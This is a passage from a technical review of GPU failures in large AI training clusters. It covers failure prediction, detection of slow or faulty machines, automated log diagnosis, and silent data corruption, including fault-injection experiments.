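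Ten failures in two days is realistic for interruptions of all kinds, and close to the rate in Meta's Llama 3 training. GPU failures alone are rarer. In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, the NVIDIA engineers Hoffman and Smith (2026) describe a 0.01% failure rate as a daily certainty in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, which would mean about two failures in 48 hours. The permissible false-positive rate then drops to 0.004%, and it is lower still for a predictor of one type of fault, which has fewer failures to find.

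*Prediction of GPU Failures Under Deep Learning Workloads* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022), an earlier ByteDance study, used 350 million records from March to June 2021, covering three older GPU models. The best single prediction model had a precision of 46.3% in April. Requiring three models to agree raised it to 58.2%, and retraining every three days on recent data raised it to 80.0%. Retraining was necessary because fixed models quickly became less accurate. In an initial test, precision fell by 29% to 43% within six days, depending on the model, perhaps because of driver upgrades or changes in the machine rooms.

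Liu and colleagues' headline figure is an average precision of 84.0% over three months. For each test period, they trained models on the previous 9, 12 and 15 days and used whichever had the highest precision in that period. An operator can't know in advance which model that will be. With a fixed 15 days of training data, the average was about 80.5%.

The system with the highest precision had a recall of only 12% to 13%. The researchers flagged at most the 2% of cases with the highest scores, while one in nine test cases was a failure, so even a perfect predictor would have caught only 18% of the failures.

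That ratio of one failure to eight healthy cases also inflates the precision. At 84.0% precision and 12.6% recall, the false-positive rate is about 0.3%. If the sampled healthy cases were typical and only one GPU in 1,000 were about to fail, the same system would have a precision of about 4%.

Sun and colleagues later tried this method on Falcon's data, and its precision was between 0.3% and 8.3%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the original version also used the GPU's type, age, location and driver version, which Falcon's data mostly lacked.

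Some published figures are much higher. Cai, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting machine degradation of GPU Clusters*, report a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.90 after tuning their neural networks for each use. But according to Sun and colleagues, that system mainly scores windows of time rather than issuing a single warning per device. Successive windows from one failing machine look alike, so one easy failure can produce many correct predictions.

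### GPUs that vanish without warning

A GPU may fall off the bus without warning, whereas overheating and worn memory can leave traces for hours or days. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) reports seven incidents of GPUs falling off the bus at the GWDG, a scientific computing centre in Göttingen. In the five with usable telemetry, temperature, power and the other readings gave little or no consistent warning, mostly staying in their normal range until they stopped arriving.

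The failure showed up as missing data. When one GPU drops out, the machine's monitoring program often keeps reporting the others, so the machine can look healthy. Software that treats gaps as noise, or fills them in, hides the failure. An alarm that compares the number of GPUs reporting with the number installed would catch it. In June 2025, one machine's GPU readings vanished many hours before the centre's health check flagged the problem, although that check ran every 30 minutes. An alarm on missing readings would have flagged the problem sooner, but still after the failure.

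Five incidents on two machines are a small sample. The telemetry recorded only one reading every ten minutes, so it could have missed a brief voltage or temperature spike. Bidollahkhani and colleagues also dated each incident by the sudden drop in the number of readings, which partly explains why the failures coincide so closely with missing data. Readings can also go missing for harmless reasons, such as a restart of the monitoring software, and the five cases provide no false-positive rate for an alarm on missing data.

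The study reports lead times for substitute events rather than actual failures, because the telemetry had no exact failure labels. The researchers defined these events as periods of at least three successive windows with unusual temperature patterns, then let each detector flag 1% of all windows. The best detector, which combined GPU readings with signs of trouble in the monitoring system, flagged these periods 70 minutes ahead on average, compared with 20 minutes for the same method on GPU readings alone. Its median lead time was only 15 minutes. The 1% limit also allows many alarms. With a new window every ten minutes, it comes to about 1.4 flagged windows per machine per day, or 1,800 a day in a cluster of 1,250 machines with eight GPUs each.

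Lablup's cluster recorded readings every 30 seconds, so it offers a partial check on whether coarse sampling was to blame. Lablup identified 21 failures in 55 days, and Xid messages gave the machine and time for ten of them. For these ten, it compared hundreds of readings from the failing machine with those from the other 59 running the same job. No single reading stood out consistently, even when the same machine failed twice in a similar way. The clearest differences reported, such as a sharp fall in the number of signals from devices to the main processor, occurred when the Xid message appeared, so they were symptoms of the failure and could not have been used to predict it.

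One GPU in that cluster did show a long decline. Its count of memory rows remapped after correctable errors climbed slowly, then passed 200 within about a week and reached 254. The driver logged no Xid error. The host eventually stopped recognizing the GPU, and engineers replaced it. NVIDIA advises that operators can ignore correctable errors, but Lablup suggests watching for a rapid rise. A single case can't establish how often such a rise leads to failure.

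### Ranking machines by risk

If many failures have no clear precursor, an operator may do better to identify the machines most likely to fail than to predict when they will fail. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Don't Predict, Prioritize*. In telemetry from a cluster with thousands of GPUs, they found that double-bit memory errors and lost GPUs occurred largely at random in time, with only faint signals beforehand. Their system, HeaRank, therefore ranks machines using stable patterns in their past failures.

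In live use, 64% of later failures occurred on the 5% of machines that HeaRank ranked as riskiest, compared with 21% for the previous system's top 5% and the 5% that would be expected from a random choice. Some hardware in other clusters also had repeated problems. On Delta, a few GPUs produced most of the errors, and both Göttingen machines failed more than once.

A ranking like this is a poor reason to remove hardware. If ten of 1,250 machines were about to fail, the top 5% would include about 62 machines, and only six or seven of those would fail. The ranking is much more useful for assigning work. The other 95% of machines would have 36% of the failures, so a long job run only on them would see about 62% fewer failures per machine than the average across all machines. Short jobs that are easy to repeat could run on the riskier machines.

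Past errors are less useful for predicting a component's first failure. *Cordial* (Gu, Gu and colleagues) examined more than 80,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the type used in data-center GPUs, and found that errors often come in sudden bursts, which is a problem for methods that rely on earlier errors. *Evaluating Forecasting Techniques for Hardware Errors on a Large-scale HPC System* (Liao, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result from seven years of general hardware error logs from the Theta supercomputer. Its models could forecast errors that occurred regularly, but had difficulty with rare errors and bursts.

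Cloud customers can already use predictions to schedule jobs. Google Cloud's *Enable node health prediction in a GKE cluster* describes a label that marks machines likely to degrade within the next five hours. A program updates the label every ten minutes, and the scheduler can avoid placing new jobs on marked machines. Google Cloud gives no precision or recall for these labels. A false alarm does less harm here than in ByteDance's deployment, because the scheduler withholds new jobs from the machine without interrupting running ones.

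## Finding the faulty machine in a running job

When a GPU fails without warning, the operator has to find it after the job has slowed down or stopped. The job's overall behavior provides few clues, because one faulty GPU can produce the same symptom on all the others.

### Why every GPU shows the same symptom

GPUs in a training job exchange data through collective operations, in which every GPU in a group has to take part. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, usually carries out these operations. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of four GPUs passing pieces of data around a ring. If GPU 0 sends slowly, the other three finish the first step on time, but GPU 1 then has to wait for GPU 0's data. In the next step GPU 2 waits for GPU 1, and soon all four are late. They finish the operation together, so their total times look alike.

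The delay also spreads to other groups, because each GPU belongs to several. A GPU may combine gradients with one group and pass intermediate results to another. A stall can reach the whole cluster within a few hundred milliseconds, so telemetry sampled once a second usually can't show where it started.

A hang can leave even less evidence. In one failure at ByteDance, a GPU became defective and all the GPUs stalled almost simultaneously, with no error message on any machine. The job ended ten minutes later, when NCCL's time limit expired. Engineers could reproduce the fault only by training a GPT-2 model on several machines for more than six hours. When an error message does appear, it can point to the wrong machine. Wang (2026), in *SCOUT*, notes that a healthy GPU may be the first to report that an operation has timed out.

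Estimates of how often slow GPUs delay a job vary widely. *GREYHOUND* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied a shared cluster with more than 10,000 GPUs. Slowdowns there lasted from under a minute to nearly ten hours, and large jobs took 1.34 times as long on average. An earlier version of the study, *Falcon* (2024), found that slowdowns affected 59% of jobs with 512 to 1,024 GPUs, according to Lablup. It is unrelated to ByteDance's failure predictor of the same name.

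That percentage comes from only 27 jobs, according to Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*. Their own study covers 3,079 jobs on a dedicated cluster, 562 of them with at least 512 GPUs. Slow workers affected 42.5% of the jobs and wasted 10.4% of all GPU hours. The main causes were uneven work between pipeline stages and pauses while the program cleaned up its memory, rather than faulty hardware. Using a narrower definition, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *FLARE* counted sudden drops in speed in 57 of 3,047 jobs (1.9%) and subtle but persistent slowdowns in another 78.

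If uneven work is the most common cause of slowness, many of the slowest GPUs are healthy, and an operator who replaced the slowest machine would often replace a good one.

### Comparing GPUs that should behave alike

A fixed limit for each sensor works poorly because normal readings depend on the job. In *Minder*, Deng, Shi and colleagues (2024) give the example of a GPU at 70 °C, which is normal at a clock speed of 1,800 MHz but abnormal at 1,350 MHz. The common remedy is to compare GPUs doing the same work at the same time, as ByteDance's Falcon does to forecast failures.

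Suppose eight GPUs do identical work and draw the following power:

| GPU | Power (W) | Distance from median (W) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 694 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 703 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 697 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 706 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 450 | 250 | 48.2 |
| 6 | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 704 | 4 | 0.8 |

The median power is 700 W, and the median of the eight distances is 3.5 W. The score measures each GPU's distance in units of this typical distance:

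score = |power − median| / (1.4826 × median distance)

The factor 1.4826 makes the unit comparable to a standard deviation when the readings follow a normal distribution. With a common threshold of 3.5, only GPU 5 counts as an outlier.

The mean and standard deviation would work badly here because the outlier distorts both. The mean is 669 W and the standard deviation is 89 W, so GPU 5 is only about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. In a group of *n* GPUs, no reading can be more than (*n* − 1)/√*n* standard deviations from the mean. For eight GPUs, that limit is about 2.47, so an alarm set at three standard deviations could never go off.

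Low power draw can be a sign of a faulty machine. *Guard* (Liu, Patni et al., 2026) describes machines at Amazon that drew 10–15% less power than the cluster average and did noticeably less computation, although their utilization and clock speed looked normal. Overheating can also slow a machine. In the same cluster, a GPU at 77 °C ran at 1.38 GHz, compared with 1.93 GHz for one at 50 °C.

But the score shows only that GPU 5 differs from the others. Suppose the eight GPUs instead form a pipeline in which GPU 5 holds fewer layers of the model. It finishes early, waits for the others and averages 450 W without being faulty. It still scores 48.2 and triggers a false alarm.

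Variation in workload can also hide a fault. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a job at Tencent that trained a model for images and text on about 4,000 GPUs. One GPU took 173 milliseconds for a calculation that took 92 milliseconds on others at the same pipeline stage. None of the three automatic checks raised an alarm, because differences in image shape routinely made such times vary by a factor of two to three. Engineers found the GPU by inspecting charts, and training returned to its expected speed after they removed the machine.

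The choice of measurement also mattered in another Tencent job, which used about 10,000 GPUs. Eight GPUs were computing at less than a fifth of the normal speed, which made a group of 32 late to a shared communication step. The other groups were already waiting, so the late group spent the least time in that step. A rule that flagged the longest communication time would have picked healthy GPUs. Separate monitoring had also reported a network port down on one of the affected machines, and operators had scheduled a network repair. But the slow calculations involved no communication, and replacing the machines solved the problem.

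The comparison therefore has to take each GPU's role into account. In Wang's design, a GPU's peers hold the same part of the model in other data-parallel replicas. Llama 3's 16,384 GPUs formed 128 replicas, so each GPU had 127 peers. An older training setup with 3,072 GPUs had only six replicas, so each GPU had five peers. The method needs a strict majority to agree, so at most two of those six GPUs can deviate.

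Even GPUs with the same role receive different data, so SCOUT has all the peers repeat a small piece of work on the same input while the job runs. It compares their speed and, to check for silent corruption, their numerical results.

### Detectors based on telemetry

Minder and Guard compare hardware readings from different machines, so they need little or no information from inside the training program. ByteDance's Minder uses readings taken every second and works in four steps:

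1. It takes one type of reading, starting with those that react most strongly to faults, and removes noise with a small neural network trained mostly on normal data.
2. For each short window of time, it calculates how far each machine's readings are from those of every other machine and adds up the distances.
3. The machine with the largest total becomes a suspect if its score exceeds a threshold.
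4. If the same machine remains the suspect for about four minutes, Minder raises an alarm. Otherwise it moves on to the next type of reading.

Deng, Shi and colleagues collected 150 faults over nine months from jobs running on 4 to 1,500 machines. They trained Minder's neural networks on the first three months and tested it on the rest. Minder had a precision of 90.4% and a recall of 88.3%, compared with 78.8% and 76.7% for a standard statistical method. These figures cover only faults that engineers could confirm afterwards, which may have been easier to detect than the others.

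Minder's widely quoted reaction time of 3.6 seconds covers only fetching and processing the data. Minder raises an alarm only after the readings have stayed abnormal for four minutes, and ByteDance runs the check periodically, for example every eight minutes. At that interval, the alarm would come roughly 4 to 12 minutes after the readings change, which is still faster than the manual search, which took more than half an hour on average and sometimes days.

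The most informative reading often came from outside the GPU. In ByteDance's records, 80% of memory (ECC) errors changed the machine's CPU usage, while 66% changed the GPU readings. The faulty machine's process stops, while those on other machines keep running as they wait for it. A slow PCI Express link always showed up in network congestion messages. Adding more GPU readings, including temperature and clock speed, increased recall but caused more false alarms.

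Minder misses faults that spread too quickly or affect many machines at once. When a network switch restarts, 32 machines can go offline together, so no single one stands out. ByteDance monitors the switches separately to catch such cases.

Amazon's Guard samples temperature, clock speed, power and network readings every 30 to 60 seconds and compares them across the machines in a job. It flags a machine only if several readings stay abnormal over successive checks. In a test on 1,000 degraded and 1,000 healthy samples, it missed 7.8% of the degraded ones and wrongly flagged 12.4% of the healthy ones.

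In that balanced test, 88% of the alarms were correct. If only 1% of a cluster's machines were slow, about 7% of the alarms would be correct, assuming the healthy samples were typical of the whole cluster.

Guard limits the damage from false alarms by using training step time as the main signal. A flagged machine stays in the job if training is not slower. If training slows by around 10%, the operator waits until the next checkpoint to replace the machine, and at 20% or more the job restarts immediately with a replacement. The removed machine must go through one to two hours of tests under sustained load before it can return.

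These tests seem to have helped more than the telemetry. Adding online monitoring raised the average time between failures from 8.1 to 9.2 hours, while improving the tests raised it to 16.7 hours. Amazon measured this in production rather than in a controlled experiment, so changes in the jobs or the hardware may have contributed.

### Looking inside the communication

Hardware telemetry can show that a machine is behaving differently, but not which GPU first failed to send its data. To find that GPU, ByteDance's Mycroft records the progress of collective operations inside NCCL, typically every 100 milliseconds. It counts how many pieces of data are ready on the GPU, how many the network card has sent, and how many the card has confirmed as delivered. If 100 pieces are ready but the card has sent only 60, the problem is in the network or at the receiver. If the card has delivered every piece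 that was ready and is waiting for more, the GPU is probably holding up the operation.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues first tested Mycroft by causing seven types of fault on a system with 32 A100 GPUs. It located all of them within 13 seconds. They also tried NVIDIA's profiler Nsight Systems on two of the faults, and it showed the same delay or missing operation on every GPU.

In production, Mycroft detected 90% of stalls within 15 seconds. About 60% of its analyses took less than 20 seconds, and all took less than a minute. These percentages measure speed, not accuracy. In November and December 2024, Mycroft ran 1,253 analyses and narrowed the problem to a single network connection in 705 of them, or 56%. Deng, Zhang and colleagues could not determine a false-positive rate, because engineers can't establish the true cause of every incident.

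Mycroft also reacts only to large changes. In ByteDance's configuration, it starts an analysis when throughput falls by half or the time between operations doubles. A 20% slowdown, which is enough for Guard to restart the job, would not trigger an analysis.

Tencent's ARGUS is more sensitive because it times individual calculations on each GPU, which slows training by less than 2%. Zhou and colleagues report five incidents from a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. The automatic checks pointed to the right GPUs or communication group in three of them. In another, they missed the slow GPU described above. In the last, they detected irregular delays but did not locate the source, which was software compiling code during training. These five incidents were selected, so they can't establish an overall detection rate.

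Published figures for similar systems are hard to compare. *Holmes* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports 97.2% accuracy, but that figure comes from simulations based on recorded jobs. Its prototype located problems within 30.3 seconds. Alibaba's Aegis, unrelated to ByteDance's AEGIS, records the duration and speed of network transfers. Deng, Zhang and colleagues argue that these measurements mainly show whether the network cards work and can't be used to trace how a fault spreads between GPUs.

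When a job hangs completely, comparing what each process is running can be enough to find the cause. In one ByteDance job, engineers collected the list of active functions from each process and grouped identical lists. This made it easy to spot one process that was stuck loading data while its partners waited for that data, so there was no need to suspect a GPU.

### Reading logs automatically

A failed job can leave thousands of messages, most of them consequences of the original problem. The simplest tools search this text for known errors. *GPUAlert* (Agarwal and Ekbal, 2026) describes a program that starts a training job, saves its output and emails the user a likely cause when the job ends. The program reads what the training job prints, not the driver log. It checks 15 text patterns, from specific to general, and the first match determines the result. A message about insufficient GPU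 memory therefore takes priority over the general Python error that accompanies it.

Agarwal and Ekbal produced 360 logs by deliberately causing 12 types of failure on a single V100, a GPU model from 2017. GPUAlert's average F1 score across these types was 0.997 out of 1. The researchers used artificial logs for three more types because they could not reproduce those failures on their machine. These included errors in communication between GPUs, which matter most in a large cluster.

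The near-perfect score is not very surprising, since repeated injections of the same fault probably produce very similar text. A better test used 24 logs from public bug reports that were not used to write the rules. GPUAlert classified 23 of them correctly (96%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 100%). A keyword search without the fixed order classified 17 correctly.

Most of GPUAlert's categories are ordinary software problems, such as a missing file or a division by zero. GPUAlert can spare an operator from searching for a hardware fault that doesn't exist, but it can't identify the bad GPU in a large job. Agarwal and Ekbal say it is unsuitable for jobs on several machines, where a process may hang without printing anything.

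For those jobs, software has to combine logs from many machines. *L4* describes a system that uses patterns across jobs, machines and time to find the relevant log messages and the faulty machine. The system did better than earlier log-analysis methods on real-world data.

NVIDIA released Attribution as open-source software in November 2026. *Diagnose Distributed AI Workload Failures with NVIDIA Attribution* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes its four stages. The software first determines which machines the job used and when. It then collects the job's program output, driver messages, scheduler history and telemetry. Next, it extracts important events, such as Xid messages and NCCL errors, and applies fixed rules about their timing and relationships to separate the cause from its consequences. Finally, it reports the likely cause, the affected machines and the supporting evidence. In NVIDIA's example,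 a poor NVLink signal on one machine causes NCCL errors on other GPUs.

With fixed rules, the same records always lead to the same diagnosis, and an engineer can check how the software reached it. The diagnosis can still be wrong, particularly if the original fault left no message. NVIDIA says it uses Attribution to analyze millions of jobs a week on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, but it doesn't report how often the diagnoses are correct.

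Minerva, which NVIDIA announced in October 2026, monitors the whole data center continuously. According to *NVIDIA launches Minerva to monitor sprawling AI factory GPU fleets* (Rojas, 2026), it maps the connections between GPUs, switches, cables and jobs. Machine-learning models then look for unusual behaviour, predict failures and group related alarms into one incident with a likely cause. The cloud company IREN already uses it, and IBM, Tesla and others plan to. Rojas reports no precision, recall or false-positive rate. To learn how far to trust either tool, operators would have to test it on past failures whose causes their engineers have confirmed, and on healthy jobs to count the false alarms.

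## Defective GPUs that leave no trace in the logs

Diagnostic tools such as Attribution and Minerva start from an error message or an unusual reading. A GPU that silently computes wrong results may produce neither. To learn what outward signs such a GPU shows, researchers have to examine GPUs they already know to be defective. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 such GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters.

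Defective chips are rare, but any large cluster probably has some. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 per million compute chips at Google silently corrupt data. Rates on 11 hardware platforms ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, and the true rates may be higher because no test finds every defect. Meta (2025) reports a similar rate of about one fault per thousand devices. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would contain about ten defective ones.

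### How ByteDance found its 23 defective GPUs

Ten of the 23 GPUs failed an offline test in which engineers ran real training workloads and checked the numerical results. Engineers discovered the other 13 during training jobs. Some crashed the job or stopped it with an error about mismatched data. With others, the job kept running but produced strange results, such as a loss (the measure of the model's error) that jumped or became NaN ("not a number"). Software bugs can cause all of these symptoms, so engineers usually looked for a bug first, sometimes for weeks.

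The corrupted token bookkeeping described earlier is an example. The program counts how many tokens go to each sub-network, and separately fills in a table that marks where each token goes. If four tokens should go to two sub-networks, two to each, but the faulty GPU marks only three in the table, the program collects three rows of data, cannot split them into two and two, and stops. In a related case, the GPU miscalculated a remainder that the program used as a position in a table. The position was outside the table, and the job crashed a few lines of code later.

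In another case, engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss jumped in six of them, at different steps. A software bug would normally cause trouble at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and took the affected machines offline to look for a defective GPU. The varying steps were only weak evidence of a hardware fault, because ordinary training isn't exactly repeatable. GPUs can add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the rounding.

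### Ageing or manufacturing defects

Zheng and colleagues recorded when each confirmed fault first appeared:

| Time of detection | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | 25% |
| First two months of use | 25% |
| Two to six months | 10% |
| Around one year | 40% |

The main cause of these silent faults appears to be wear rather than manufacturing defects. The GPU vendor's analysis suggests that heavy computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the arithmetic circuits. Once a GPU began corrupting results, its error rate usually increased. Meta likewise describes devices that fail their checks only after months of use.

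But these are the dates when someone noticed the fault, which may be long after it began. A factory defect can go unnoticed until a job runs the operation that triggers it. The rising error rates are better evidence of wear, since an unnoticed factory defect would not necessarily get worse.

Mitra and colleagues attribute Google's cases to manufacturing defects. Some of these defects cause errors from the start, and others develop into faults early in a chip's life, well before normal ageing should matter. Google sent a selection of its defective chips back to the vendors. Of these, 29% failed tests they had previously passed, so they had changed since manufacture. Another 28% had defects the vendor's tests did not cover. The two explanations are partly compatible, because heavy use could worsen a weak spot from the factory. Under either explanation, a test at delivery can't rule out later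 corruption.

### Which calculations fail

The first errors detected on the defective GPUs occurred in nine different operations. The published percentages correspond to four GPUs whose first detected error was in matrix multiplication, four in the routing of tokens to sub-networks, and three in attention, the operation by which a language model relates tokens to one another. Each of the other six operations accounted for two GPUs, and one of these operations simply calculates a mean.

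Zheng and colleagues tested the four GPUs with matrix multiplication errors in six number formats:

| GPU | FP32 | FP64 | BF16 | FP16 | TF32 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |

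FP32 and FP64 store each number in 32 and 64 bits, respectively. The test ran these two formats on the GPU's general arithmetic units and the other four on the tensor cores. All four GPUs gave correct results in the 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. Large language models typically train in BF16, so a stress test that multiplied matrices only in that format would have passed all four GPUs. Zheng and colleagues suggest that high-precision circuits fail more often because they are larger and more complex.

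Four GPUs are too few to establish a rule, and another ByteDance study includes a counterexample. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a GPU that failed in BF16 matrix multiplication. The wrong values formed a regular pattern, mostly in runs of four. The researchers traced them to one of the chip's many execution units, number 94. Its matrix hardware made errors, while its ordinary arithmetic hardware handled the same inputs correctly. Such a small defect would be hard to see in telemetry that covers the whole chip, and the faulty unit presumably takes about as much time and power to produce a wrong result as a right one.

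Whether a defective GPU makes errors can also depend on the input values. Zheng and colleagues had three defective GPUs multiply FP32 matrices containing numbers from different ranges between −10 and 10. Two made errors in every range, and the third only in certain ranges. The third GPU's errors were smaller than 0.001, small enough for later calculations to absorb, but one of the other two made errors on the order of 10,000.

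Even identical inputs do not always trigger the fault. Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a defective GPU. One value should have been −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. When they trained a small language model 50 times on the same GPU, only one run differed from the others.

Error rates among defective chips at ByteDance ranged from an error in every replay to one in 100 million replays. Mitra and colleagues checked parts of real training jobs on specialized AI chips that Google already knew were defective. The median error rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days of checking. If errors came at a constant rate, an eight-hour test with a similar workload would catch a chip with the median error rate less than 1% of the time.

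### What the counters and sensors showed

Zheng and colleagues also compared the defective GPUs with healthy ones on the standard monitoring indicators. They found no difference in machine check exceptions (a processor's own reports of hardware errors), performance counters (records of how much work of each kind it has done), or status registers (which hold information about the device's state). The ECC error count did not correlate with the silent corruption, and the researchers saw no anomalies in clock frequencies or thermal limits. They conclude that no side signals reveal the defect, so detection has to rely on checking the results of the computation.

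This is the most direct evidence so far on whether telemetry can expose such GPUs, but it is limited. Zheng and colleagues describe the comparison in a few sentences and do not give the readings, the sampling interval or a statistical test. They do not mention power draw or Xid messages. They also do not report training a detector on the readings, so a faint pattern across several of them remains possible. Even if all 23 GPUs looked normal, a 95% confidence interval would allow up to 15% of similar GPUs to show a visible sign.

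That calculation also assumes that the 23 GPUs were a random sample of defective GPUs, which they probably weren't. Operators remove GPUs that overheat or have serious memory errors, so a defective GPU with those symptoms would probably be removed before anyone traced silent corruption to it. The 23 are therefore likely to be GPUs that ordinary monitoring had missed. They are the relevant group for an operator who already monitors telemetry, but they can't show what defective GPUs look like in general.

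Timing FP64 matrix multiplications would have exposed one of the GPUs, which got them all wrong and took 50 times as long as normal. But language models are rarely trained in FP64, so a normal job might never have run these multiplications.

Logs sometimes contain traces of the damage. Meta's Hardware Sentinel looks for program errors that concentrate on one processor core, and according to Meta it outperforms test-based methods by 41%. When Zheng and colleagues applied it to GPUs, it covered 17.5% of the defective ones, which would be seven of the 40 that ByteDance had confirmed by then. It could not identify the faulty GPU in any of these cases, and the researchers add that logs show abnormal behaviour only after the corruption has happened.

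Google has had more success with indirect signs such as crashes, hangs and other suspicious events, which exposed 49% of the defective machines on one of its server platforms. One rule for CPUs flags a core if the operating system crashes at least five times in 30 days, at least 80% of the crashes occur on that core, and the crashes involve at least three different functions. In further tests, over 70% of the flagged cores showed silent corruption, fewer than 10% showed none, and the rest were unclear.

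These results may not carry over to GPUs. The 49% includes machines with any kind of defective chip, not only those that silently corrupt data. The rule for CPUs also works because the operating system runs on the cores, so a crash can be traced to a particular core. A GPU's error usually appears in the training program, often after the wrong number has spread to other GPUs.

### A flipped bit that ECC missed

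In a case found by Lei and colleagues, a GPU stored a 32-bit number during the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and read it again during the backward pass, which computes the gradients. In between, one bit had changed from 0 to 1. ECC should correct a single flipped bit, but it did not react. This contradicts the reasoning of Zheng and colleagues, who rule out memory as a source of the corruption because ECC protects it.

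Lei and colleagues traced the fault to the GPU's high-bandwidth memory and suspect that the ECC mechanism itself failed. The bit may instead have flipped on the way to or from the memory, where ECC does not cover it. In either case, an ECC error count of zero would not prove that the memory was sound.

The disagreement is a little surprising because the two teams both worked with ByteDance and share several authors. They may have examined different GPUs. Memory was at fault in only one of the eight defective machines that Lei and colleagues list, and the other seven made errors in computation, so memory is probably the less common source. But eight machines are too few for a reliable estimate.

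A second case shows that a faulty GPU can pass offline tests. A diagnostic tool had found a memory fault that corrupted results in one GPU. Lei and colleagues rebooted the system, and the GPU immediately passed every offline test. A month later, ByteDance's AEGIS, which checks calculations during training, detected the GPU corrupting data again, and the diagnostic tool reported the same fault.

An operator who routinely reboots and retests suspect machines would have returned this GPU to service. Similarly, vendors can't reproduce any fault in 36% of the chips Google sends back. A history of corruption, stored under the GPU's permanent identifier, may therefore be better evidence than one successful test.

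### Training on machines removed from service

A defective chip can leave both the training loss and the telemetry looking normal. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) measured what real defects do to a model, using machines that Amazon's cloud service had removed after they failed its stress tests. Most earlier research had simulated the faults. This study's researchers, from Amazon and Harvard, are not the team behind HeaRank. The study calls the chips accelerators and does not identify them as GPUs.

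Ma and colleagues paired 15 defective machines with 15 healthy ones and trained the same model on both machines of each pair at the same time. They fixed the order of all calculations, and confirmed that the healthy machines agreed exactly with one another. Any difference on a defective machine was therefore silent corruption. They measured it in three ways:

1. They compared the output of each part of the model and replaced the defective machine's values with the correct ones before the next part began, so errors could not build up.
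2. They compared the gradients after each step, then copied the healthy machine's weights to the defective one.
3. They let the errors accumulate, both while training a model with 8 billion weights from scratch and while fine-tuning (further training) an existing model on question-answering tasks.

Results for four of the defective machines show how little the number of errors says about the damage:

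| Machine | Wrong values in attention outputs | Largest gradient error | Accuracy on CosmosQA after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | None | 90.8% |
| 2 | None | 0.2% | 90.8% |
| 6 | 1 in 600 million | 0.4% | 0% |
| 10 | 1 in 210 | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| 11 | 1 in 35 | 5.1% | 90.6% |

The attention outputs are from the forward pass, and the gradient error is relative to the size of the correct gradient. Machine 11 had the largest gradient error of the 15 machines, at 5.1%. Individual values could be off by much more, in the worst case by a factor of trillions. The errors came in bursts, and some machines computed everything correctly for long periods.

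During training from scratch, the loss on every defective machine was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one, but the weights drifted apart. Machine 13's weights matched the healthy machine's exactly for about 450 steps, then began to diverge quickly. The weights drifted at about the same speed on most machines, although the machines' error rates differed enormously. Ma and colleagues infer that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface (how the loss varies with the weights) then determines how fast the paths separate.

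A different training path does not necessarily produce a worse model. On 14 of the 15 defective machines, corruption changed at most 6.2% of the answers on CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed 6.7%. On the remaining defective machine, machine 6, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the resulting model answered no question correctly. The loss also jumped on machines 4 and 7, but training recovered before fine-tuning ended.

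These experiments ran on one machine at a time. In a large cluster, combining updates with healthy replicas would dilute a small gradient error, but a gradient trillions of times too large could still dominate the result. The machines also had defects that Amazon's stress tests could catch, and defects that pass such tests may behave differently.

Measuring a GPU closely can hide its fault. Ma and colleagues found that machine 14 rarely made errors when they compared every part of the model, which slowed the computation, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they used the lighter check once per step. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar effect at ByteDance, where detailed monitoring of the calculations lowered the error rates of two defective GPUs.

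Heavy load may trigger some of the errors. On machines 10 and 11, they were most frequent in the first few steps, probably because starting the job put extra load on the system. Telemetry could show when a GPU is under such load, but a healthy GPU doing the same work would presumably have similar readings. Ma and colleagues could not test what triggered the errors because they had no physical access to the machines and could not examine individual components or detailed environmental conditions.

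## Experiments that inject faults into training

Defective GPUs are difficult to experiment on because their errors are often rare and researchers cannot choose which calculation goes wrong. Researchers therefore also use fault injection, which means deliberately creating faults in healthy hardware or in a simulation of it. They know exactly which number they changed and when, so they can compare the run with an identical one without the fault and count how many faults a detector misses. They can also repeat the experiment as often as they like. However, the results apply to real defects only to the extent that the injected faults resemble them.

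### Circuits, instructions and finished results

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares three levels at which researchers can inject a fault. The most realistic method is to simulate the chip's circuits and break one of them, which shows how the error travels through the chip. But the simulation can be orders of magnitude slower than a real GPU, and the designs of the newest chips are usually secret.

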